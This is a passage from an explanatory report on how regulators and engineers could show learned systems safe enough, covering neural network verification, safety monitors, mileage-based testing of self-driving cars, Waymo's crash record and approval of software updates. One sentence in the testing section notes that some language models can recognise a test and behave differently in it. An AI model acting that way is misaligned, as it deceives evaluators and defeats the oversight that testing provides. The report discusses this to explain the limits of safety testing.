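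So far, engineers have shown that learned systems can fit the existing process only where failure would have limited consequences. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Christensen and colleagues cite successful demonstrations up to level C for selected uses, such as reading runway signs, but say that standard verification methods are insufficient for levels A and B.

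EASA is still preparing its rules, according to the programme for an EASA conference in September 2026. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and opened it for three months of public comment. The proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it covers AI that assists or teams with people, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also consulted on a new edition of its technical guidance, which extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

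Industry is writing a standard to go with such rules. SAE International and EUROCAE, which set technical standards for aerospace, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee first examined why existing standards could not be relied on for AI, and published the results in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The new standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, covers the development of aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Three supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

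A shared standard would spare each manufacturer from negotiating its own method with the authorities and would let reviewers compare applications. But it would not complete the specification of a vision system. Even if a committee agreed on how to collect and check images of runways, it could not describe every possible image of a runway.

### What engineers can prove

For some networks, engineers can prove that a stated property holds for every input in a defined range, including untested ones. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, which tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for typical aircraft computers. As an experiment, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but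 Katz and colleagues pointed out that simulations could not rule out faulty advice between the tested situations.

Their method, Reluplex, relies on the simple structure of these networks. Each neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Given which neurons are at zero, the rest of the network is a linear calculation, and a standard algorithm can work out whether any input would violate the property. Each network has 300 neurons, so there are far too many combinations to check them all. Reluplex starts without fixing the neurons' states and considers a neuron's two possibilities separately only when it has to. Unless it runs out of time, it either proves that no input violates the property or finds one that does.

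Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on dozens. One was that a network must never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under specified conditions. Six properties held on every network checked. A seventh held on 41 of 45 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four, as it did on an eighth property. For a ninth, it found an input on which the network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, and the researchers planned to correct this by retraining.

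The remaining property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks with reported results. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. So even experts writing one narrow requirement for a well-understood task had asked for something they did not need. It can be right to change a requirement after a system fails it, but a regulator should ask for the reasons, since a developer could excuse a real fault in the same way.

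Reluplex used rounded arithmetic to save time, so rounding errors may have affected its proofs. Even perfect proofs of the ten properties would not show whether the advice is right in the many encounters those properties do not cover.

Verification tools have improved since then, and an annual competition gives some idea of what they can now do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on networks of very different sizes. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each, while the largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million. But the properties to be verified for that classifier concern changes to pixels in particular images, sometimes only one pixel. The competition also included vision transformers, a more complex design related to the one behind today's language models. The competing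 team that proposed this task cut the networks to about 70,000 parameters to make them easier to verify, and the resulting networks classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

The properties that verification tools try to prove about neural networks are often very narrow. One task is to prove that an image classifier for indoor robots gives the same answer when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is much less than a robot moves when crossing a room. Several tools also returned incorrect results or failed to back up a violation they claimed to have found. Some inputs violated a property on one computer but not on another because the computers rounded numbers differently. An approval based on a proof would therefore have to cover the hardware as well as the network.

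Some researchers have found a way to state broader properties for vision systems. They train a second network to generate images from a few numbers, such as an aircraft's position and angle on a taxiway, and connect it to the network that steers. They can then try to prove that the steering stays within set limits for every position in a range, without having to define all taxiway images, which would be impossible. But the proof applies only to images that the generator, itself a learned system, can produce. If the generator never produces images with snow, the proof does not cover snowy taxiways.

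### Correcting every known error

ACAS Xu is unusual because its original table gives an answer for every situation it lists. Christensen and colleagues use tables of this kind as complete specifications for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. They compare a network's advice with the table at every point and store the correct answer wherever the two differ. In operation, the software uses the stored correction if there is one and the network otherwise. The networks for horizontal manoeuvres were right at 99.65% of the points, and the corrections covered the rest. A less accurate network would be equally safe by this measure but would need more corrections.

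The guarantee applies only to points in the table. Measurements from real aircraft fall between these points, so the software rounds each one to the nearest point. The researchers leave proving the guarantee between points to future work. They also fixed both aircraft at one speed in the horizontal system. A full version would need about 1.2 billion points for each part of the table, compared with 53,792 in theirs.

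The memory saving is also unconvincing at this reduced scale. The horizontal system uses 4.76 megabytes. It has 40 parts, so it covers about 2.2 million points, and a plain list with one byte of advice for each point would need only about 2 megabytes. The study is better evidence that the correction method works than that it is worth using. The method also requires a complete table to start from, and no such table exists for pedestrians.

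### A monitor that can override the learned part

Engineers can also leave the learned part unspecified and put a limit on what it can do. They pair it with a small conventional program that monitors the situation and takes over if a safety rule is about to be broken. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the rule could be a minimum distance:

minimum distance = vt + v² ÷ 2d

In this formula, v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and d is the rate at which they slow the car. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is about 43 metres. If the obstacle is any closer, the monitor applies the brakes, whatever the learned part recommends. Engineers can trace every line of this program to a requirement and measure its coverage with the usual methods.

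The US Air Force uses a similar arrangement to protect F-16 pilots, whose behaviour can't be fully specified in advance either. A program compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it takes control and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The task suits a monitor well because the terrain is fixed, the program can calculate the danger from a few measurements, and pulling up is almost always safe.

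A car is harder to protect. The braking rule works only if the monitor has the right distance, and if that distance comes from the network that missed the pedestrian, both will fail together. A separate radar would help, but it may mistake a harmless metal object for an obstacle and make the car brake suddenly in traffic. Engineers must then decide how many false alarms to accept, because a monitor set to require more certainty will sometimes brake too late.

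Some learned systems have no safe action to fall back on. A monitor for a program that reads chest X-rays could reject images outside the approved operating domain, such as those of children or from an unapproved scanner. It could not detect a missed case of pneumonia without a second way of reading the X-ray, and withholding every doubtful result would delay needed treatment.

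## How much testing would prove a learned system safe enough?

When engineers cannot completely specify a system or prove how it will behave, they have to test it and count the failures. The count is useful only once someone has decided how many failures are acceptable. Regulators use several kinds of threshold, and the same product can pass one and fail another.

### Safe compared with what?

Aviation uses a fixed maximum failure rate. By convention, a failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes similar requirements for other life-critical computer systems. A fixed rate gives designers a stable target, but one as strict as aviation's would keep self-driving cars off the road even if they were far safer than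 human drivers.

Self-driving cars are usually compared with human drivers, and the standard depends on which drivers are chosen. The average driver's record includes crashes by people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard by requiring the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

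That standard is easier to defend than to measure, because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, compares its software in some of its research with a model driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. It says it cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers for this reason. An average for human drivers is easier to calculate, but it changes over time, so a car can pass without having improved if human driving gets worse. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014.

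A regulator can also compare a new product with an existing one, as the FDA does in a 510(k) review. It then has to decide how much worse the new product may be, since no study can show that two products are exactly equal. The MASAI mammography trial allowed a 20% higher rate of interval cancers.

British workplace safety law instead requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that a precaution is required unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose an extra sensor costs £100 per car and would prevent ten deaths in a fleet of 100,000 cars. That is £1 million for each life saved, less than half of what the British government would spend to prevent a road death. A maker under this duty would have to fit the sensor even if its cars were already safer than any human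 driver. The rule has the advantage of becoming stricter as technology improves, but it sets no target failure rate for testers.

### How many trials without a failure?

Suppose a system fails in a share p of trials. It has a chance of 1 − p of getting through one trial, and a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n of them. A tester wants n to be large enough that a system this bad would pass by luck only 5% of the time:

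(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is about −3, and the bottom is very close to −p when p is small, so:

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

After that many trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. This means the test would wrongly pass a system with a failure rate of p or worse at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe, because that also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the same formula in ISO 21448, an international standard for automated driving, which uses it to calculate how far a car must drive without a hazardous event.

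Under the formula, a developer would need about 30,000 trials to show that its chest X-ray program clears a patient with a collapsed lung less than once in 10,000 X-rays. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day would need 300 days to collect that many, but a computer could read them all in an afternoon. Most of the work would be establishing the correct diagnosis for each image.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars would need to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had only about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, or one per 92 million miles, so a self-driving car would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

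Even a car twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail this test. It would be expected to have 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of finishing without any. A tester can decide in advance to allow some deaths, but the required distance then rises to about 435 million miles for one death and about 580 million for two. Kalra and Paddock found that the distance could reach hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the harm and the strength of the claim. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

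The formula requires 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years, for the aviation target of one failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure, and 114 years even with 10,000 copies running at once. The software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also argued in 1993 that testing could not confirm such rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges the difficulty but highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level.

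Regulators approve airliner software by relying on evidence about how engineers specified, built and checked it, as under DO-178C. Learned systems supply much less of this evidence, so their developers have to rely more on testing in the very cases where testing is weakest.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that trials are independent. If a developer tests its program on 30,000 X-rays, 100 from each of 300 patients, the program may get all of one patient's images right or all of them wrong. In the worst case, the test contains only 300 independent trials, so it shows a failure rate below 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. Road tests can have the same problem. Driving a car on the same ten streets every day for a year reveals little about how it would handle other streets, and a fault that occurs only at an unusual junction will not appear if the route has no such junction, however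 long the test lasts.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. In a 2016 exchange between safety engineers, Peter Bishop read RAND's graph as showing that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, far fewer than comparing death rates would take. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must meet "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

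A small difference between test conditions and real ones can greatly change how often a system fails. Suppose a car crashes once per million miles on dry roads and once per 10,000 miles in snow. If 0.1% of its test miles are in snow, it will crash about 1.1 times per million miles. In a city where 10% of the miles are in snow, it will crash about 11 times per million miles. Some language models can also recognise a test and may behave differently in it, so even a perfect match between test questions and real ones would not be enough to prove them safe.

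Finally, the system must stay the same throughout the test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation* explains that if a hazardous event occurs, the developer may have to modify the system and restart the test. The developer cannot keep driving until the average looks acceptable, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad system repeated chances to pass.

Reliability growth models give developers credit for the faults they have fixed by assuming that a program will keep improving at the rate seen so far. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. Under the model, the program would meet their stricter requirement for a ten-hour flight after 23 corrections, but finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years of testing. The model also assumes that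 corrections create no new faults. This is a poor assumption for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one error can change its answers on other inputs.

### Simulation and the search for hard cases

A simulator can run many cars at once, faster than real time, without hurting anyone. *TeraSim* (2025) describes one that generates ordinary traffic with rare dangerous behaviour and lets a driving program react to it. The researchers used it to test the path-choosing part of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program. In about 6,000 runs, the simulated car crashed roughly once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver.

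This is useful evidence that the program has faults. Using a simulator to show that a program has none would be much harder. In the *TeraSim* test, the simulator gave the program the true position of every object and the state of every traffic light, so the program could not fail by misidentifying something, as the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg did. Developers can also simulate camera images, but they then have to show that a network makes the same errors on artificial images as on real ones. The errors that matter most are too rare on real roads to check this well.

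Simulated traffic has the same problem. If the simulated pedestrians never walk between two lorries in the dark, a billion simulated miles will provide no evidence about how the system handles this. More miles reduce the uncertainty from chance, but not the uncertainty about whether the simulator matches real traffic.

Waymo has also simulated how its software would have acted in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that the software avoids common human errors. But the study included only crashes that had happened with human drivers, so it could not reveal crashes that the software would cause and people would avoid.

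Developers can also drive fewer test miles by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in every 10,000 miles. If a car handles 3,000 varied and realistic versions of this event without a failure, the developer can claim that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, or less than once in 10 million miles on the road. Showing this by ordinary driving would take 30 million miles.

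To get an overall failure rate, the tester has to multiply the failure rate in each situation by how often that situation occurs, and then add up the results:

overall rate = Σ (frequency of situation × failure rate in that situation)

Any situation missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated failure rate, although the situations nobody thought of may be the most dangerous. A search for hard cases is very good at finding faults to fix, but it gives a failure rate only if the tester knows how common each case is and has missed nothing important.

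### Combining several systems

Building a system from parts that need to be only moderately reliable can also avoid impossible amounts of testing. Suppose three programs vote on each decision, and each errs once in a million decisions. If their errors are independent, two of them will err together about three times in a trillion decisions. A tester could check each program in a practical amount of time and calculate the system's error rate from theirs.

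Separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. There is little reason to expect neural networks trained on similar data to do better, since a pedestrian in an unusual costume may confuse all of them.

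A developer also can't easily prove that its own versions are independent. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for a century and probably see no joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and claim a far lower failure rate than the true one. Redundancy is still worth having, especially between different kinds of sensor, but its benefit is hard to quantify.

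### Counting evidence from before the test

The formula 3 ÷ p counts only a car's mileage as evidence. It leaves out what the developer has already learned from reviewing the design, running simulations and testing the car on private tracks. Bayesian inference can combine this earlier evidence with the road test. An assessor starts with a prior, the probabilities they give to different failure rates before the test, and updates them according to how well each rate predicts the result.

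An assessor could get almost any answer by choosing a favorable prior. Conservative Bayesian inference guards against this by having the assessor state only what the earlier evidence supports, then using the most pessimistic prior consistent with that statement.

For example, suppose an assessor is willing to say only that a car has a probability θ of having a failure rate no higher than ε, a tenth of the acceptable rate p. In the worst case, the car's failure rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise just above p. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the car is acceptable is at least:

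θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If p is one death per 92 million miles and θ is 90%, about 76 million miles without a death bring this probability to 95%, compared with 275 million in the original test. The distance rises to about 300 million miles if θ is 50%, and to over 500 million if θ is 10%. The method therefore doesn't reduce the testing required when an assessor has little prior confidence.

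Research revisiting RAND's calculation has used this approach. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post by one of the research's co-authors on an engineering mailing list, calls the approach more realistic than considering only mileage, but warns that "strong claims remain hard to prove" and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. This dependence is a particular problem for a learned system, because an assessor who cannot trace its behaviour to requirements has less reason to start at 90%. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

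### The largest record so far

Paddock said in 2016 that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to GlobalSpec. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes a comparison of their crash record with that of human drivers. It covers ordinary streets but not freeways, and it includes crashes that were another driver's fault.

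| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

The first three rows of counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from the counts and account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, not for errors in the human comparison.

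Waymo based that comparison on police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It counted only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also increased the human injury rate because, by a government estimate, police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night, and it includes almost no driving in snow.

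The methods have been peer reviewed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the two main papers, both by Waymo researchers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Insurance claims allow a comparison with human drivers in modern cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models with modern safety features, so the advantage is not mainly due to Waymo's cars being newer.

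The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million miles. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. The researchers had to judge from short descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, and they counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. They relied on Waymo for the mileage, which companies have no duty to disclose. Other companies had not disclosed theirs, so outsiders could not calculate their crash rates.

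This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people on these streets than average drivers would have. Different researchers using different data have found reductions in injuries, and plausible errors in the estimates for human drivers can't explain reductions this large. The evidence is weaker that the cars meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver, though such a driver could be considerably safer than average and still be no safer than Waymo's cars.

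### What the record leaves uncertain about deaths

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, almost the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test would need if no one died. But people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, killing one person. The Waymo did not cause that crash, but a comparison with the national death rate has to count the death, because the national figure includes deaths regardless of fault.

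At the national rate, human driving over this distance would have led to about three deaths. That is too few to show a difference reliably, and the national rate is a poor match for city streets. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, so it reports them only together with serious injuries.

The fall in serious injuries suggests that deaths have fallen too, since many of the same collisions cause both, but only if the software's rare failures are no deadlier than human ones. They might be deadlier if, for example, the software made unusual mistakes at high speed, and the comparison leaves out freeways. The record also combines many versions of the software, so it is better evidence of Waymo's past performance than of the current version's safety. Waymo does not claim otherwise, and says it decides whether a new version is ready by using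 a safety case, a structured argument prepared before release.

Recent recalls show failures that crash statistics can miss. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they sometimes drove past school buses stopped with red lights flashing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the school district in Austin recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator began investigating whether the software fix had worked, because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Regulators are also investigating a January 2026 incident in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

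Later in November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because the company's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and issued two recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, where Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries. The other followed a collision and concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488, the whole fleet.

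These incidents don't cancel out the fall in injuries, and human drivers also pass stopped school buses. But injury counts leave out a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone, even if the same behaviour could kill a road worker next time. Cars that run the same software can also all share the same fault. A regulator therefore needs to count dangerous behaviour as well as crashes.

### The cost of waiting

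Waiting for better evidence also leads to more deaths if the new cars are already safer than human drivers. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared releasing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. It modelled hundreds of possible futures with different rates of adoption and improvement. Early release saved more lives over the long run in nearly all of them, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Waymo, which has a commercial interest in this conclusion, cites it to explain why it is not waiting for perfect technology.

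The benefit of self-driving cars depends heavily on how much they continue to improve. Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year, and self-driving cars cover a tenth of all miles. If the cars are 10% safer than human drivers, they prevent 400 deaths a year, or 4,000 in ten years. If they are 90% safer, they prevent 3,600 deaths in a single year. The case for early release is therefore strongest if it makes very safe cars arrive sooner, which it might do by giving developers experience and money. But if an early crash led the public to reject the technology, and this delayed the safer cars by a year, the delay would cancel most of the ten-year gain from the 10% safer cars.

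The argument also depends on knowing that the cars are 10% safer. To show this for deaths, a tester would need roughly 55 billion miles to distinguish about 540 deaths from 600. Injuries are common enough to make the comparison practical, since about 160 million miles would be enough at the human injury rate on Waymo's streets. A regulator who wanted to release cars at a 10% advantage would therefore have to rely on injuries and assume that deaths followed the same pattern. Without such evidence, a car that seems 10% safer might be 10% more dangerous, in which case releasing it early would cause more deaths.

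Another objection is that early release endangers people who never agreed to the risk. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part, and passengers choose to get into a robotaxi, but pedestrians in its path are not given a choice. Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's test. If early release kills some people who would otherwise have lived, their families can reasonably object that saving lives elsewhere, or ten years later, does not justify using their relatives in this way.

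Defenders of early release can reply that human drivers also impose risks without consent. Every country lets teenagers drive, although they crash more than older drivers, because nobody becomes experienced without practice. This is a good reply if robotaxis pose less risk to the people around them, from the start, than the drivers they replace. It fails if the average risk falls but the risk to some group rises, such as cyclists or children near schools, or if the cars start out more dangerous than human drivers and improve only later. A regulator should therefore ask for separate results for people outside the car, as Waymo provides, and should not accept a higher risk today in exchange for future benefits.

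Starting with a small fleet would limit how many people are exposed while the evidence is weak. At the human crash rates on the streets where Waymo operates, a new company could show that its injury rate was below average by driving about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, and that its serious injury rate was below average by driving about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash. A regulator could let the fleet grow after each stage. These stages can't show beforehand that the death rate is below average, because that would take hundreds of millions of miles, and a fleet that has driven that far is already part of ordinary traffic.

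## What is left of an approval when the system or its surroundings change?

An approval rests on tests of one version of a system under certain conditions, and both can change afterwards. Developers retrain systems and correct faults, as Waymo did after its cars drove past stopped school buses. Some systems keep learning in use, so their parameters change without a new release. Even a system with fixed parameters can become less accurate when patients, equipment or medical practice change, which engineers call drift.

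Lawrence Tallon heads the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices. He said of AI products that "they learn, they adapt, they drift", according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that most AI devices authorised in the United States use fixed algorithms, so updates and drift are more common problems today than learning in use. A regulator can ask to see an update before its release, but somebody has to detect drift because it happens without anyone deciding on it.

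### Is it still the system the regulator approved?

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose (quoted in Ferrario 2026, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*). A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble treats the modified system as legally new and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

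The recital is slightly broader than the definition because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance. This matters for a learned system because almost any retraining may affect accuracy, and the provider can't know whether it has until it tests the new version.

Ferrario gives the example of a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older people, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month. It also adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and a feature that explains what would have changed a patient's priority. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy holds steady and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

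Under the Act, whether a change requires a new assessment depends heavily on what the provider planned. If the first assessment covered retraining on new hospital data, the retraining is not a substantial modification, however much the parameters change. The age constraints and explanations need a new assessment if the provider had not planned them and they affect compliance. If the hospital itself makes a substantial modification, it takes on the legal duties of a provider.

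This exception for planned changes is reasonable if someone independent has examined the plan. But in seven of the Act's eight high-risk areas, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment. It can therefore write the plan, approve it and later decide that a change falls within it, all without an authority checking any of this before the new version goes into use.

Ferrario proposes a different criterion, under which a system remains the same if it keeps its function, its commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanation, and its overall score for meeting them. The hospital's program would then be a new system unless the provider had planned the changes from the start and the score has not fallen. The criterion also covers drift, because a frozen system whose score has fallen no longer counts as the same. The Act's definition does not cover drift, since it applies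 only to changes in the system itself.

Taken literally, though, the criterion is too strict, because even a small improvement would make the system count as a new one. A single score can also fail to show that the system got worse for one group of patients if it got better for another. Ferrario presents the idea as a way to think about audits, not as a tested procedure. To use it, a regulator would have to decide how large a change to tolerate and keep separate scores for the patients most at risk.

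Whether two systems count as the same also matters for copies in use at the same time. In Ferrario's example, twelve institutions license the program, and if each retrains it on its own patients, there may soon be twelve different systems under one name. Ferrario points out that the Act gives no criterion for deciding whether any two of them are the same, at least outside the products covered by older safety laws. If one institution finds a dangerous fault, the authorities have no clear rule for deciding whether the other eleven must act on it.

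### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a cleared device must normally submit a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This discourages a maker from retraining a program even when new data would improve it. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to authorise a change control plan together with a device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

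- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test the result and release it, including the scores a new version must reach.
- The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, considers the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

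Suppose the FDA has cleared a program that detects pneumonia in adults on X-rays from two brands of scanner. The description of modifications says that the manufacturer will add a third brand. Under the protocol, the manufacturer collects X-rays of 1,000 adults with pneumonia from the new scanner and keeps them out of training. The new version must detect at least 88% of these cases. It must also do no worse than the cleared version on the two older scanners because, as the impact assessment explains, training on new images can make a network less accurate on old ones. If the new version meets both requirements, the manufacturer can release it. Extending the program to children would be outside the plan, even with the same training method, because the FDA cleared it only for adults.

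A change can be good for patients and still fall outside a plan. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on such plans describes software that detects when an intensive care patient is becoming unstable. The plan would allow the maker to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. If the maker found that the software could also predict instability fifteen minutes ahead, the maker would need a new review before claiming this. The requirement is sensible because doctors may treat a patient differently on a prediction than on a detection, and nobody has yet examined the consequences.

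The protocol has to guard against inadequate versions passing by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing the test, and a maker trains twenty whose results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts or requires fresh test data. Small losses can also build up from version to version, as they can along a chain of predicates. Congress addressed one form of this problem by allowing only the version the FDA reviewed, not one changed later under a plan, to serve as a predicate for another device.

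In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found that updating a program to a more accurate version could make the people working with it perform worse. Users had learned when to trust the old version, and the new one made errors where the old one had been right. An approval protocol that tests only the program would miss this drop in performance.

Makers have used such plans for different kinds of products. In 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart, with an early version of such a plan. UpDoc's insulin software has one too. In the UK, the NHS has tried the approach on a language-model tool in the AI Airlock, the MHRA's regulatory sandbox. These cases show that the approach is workable, but they don't show how common it is or whether makers follow their protocols once the product is on sale.

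A plan for a system that learns in use is harder to write, because the maker cannot describe each future version. Chakraborty (2026) observes in *Beyond P-Values* that the FDA's guidance does not specify how to measure safety and effectiveness over time. One solution is to let a copy of the system learn in the background and put it into use only after it meets the protocol's requirements. This turns continuous learning into a series of updates, but improvements take somewhat longer to reach use.

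It does not fix the data the copy learns from. If a sepsis alarm leads a nurse to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the record will look like a false alarm. A program that learns from such records may gradually stop raising the alarms that worked. Under the AI Act, providers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, but they still have to find out which outputs had that effect.

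### How long it takes to notice a decline

Monitoring after approval sounds cheaper than a trial, because a program can log every answer it gives. The difficulty is finding out which answers were wrong. Suppose a program's sensitivity was 90% at approval, and a hospital wants to know if it has fallen to 80%. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The number of confirmed cases of the disease that it needs is approximately:

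n = [1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 69

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance at each level of sensitivity.

In 70 confirmed cases, an unchanged program would miss about 7, and one whose miss rate had doubled would miss about 14. If the hospital investigates whenever there are 12 or more misses, it has about a 4% chance of investigating the unchanged program and about a 77% chance of investigating the worse one.

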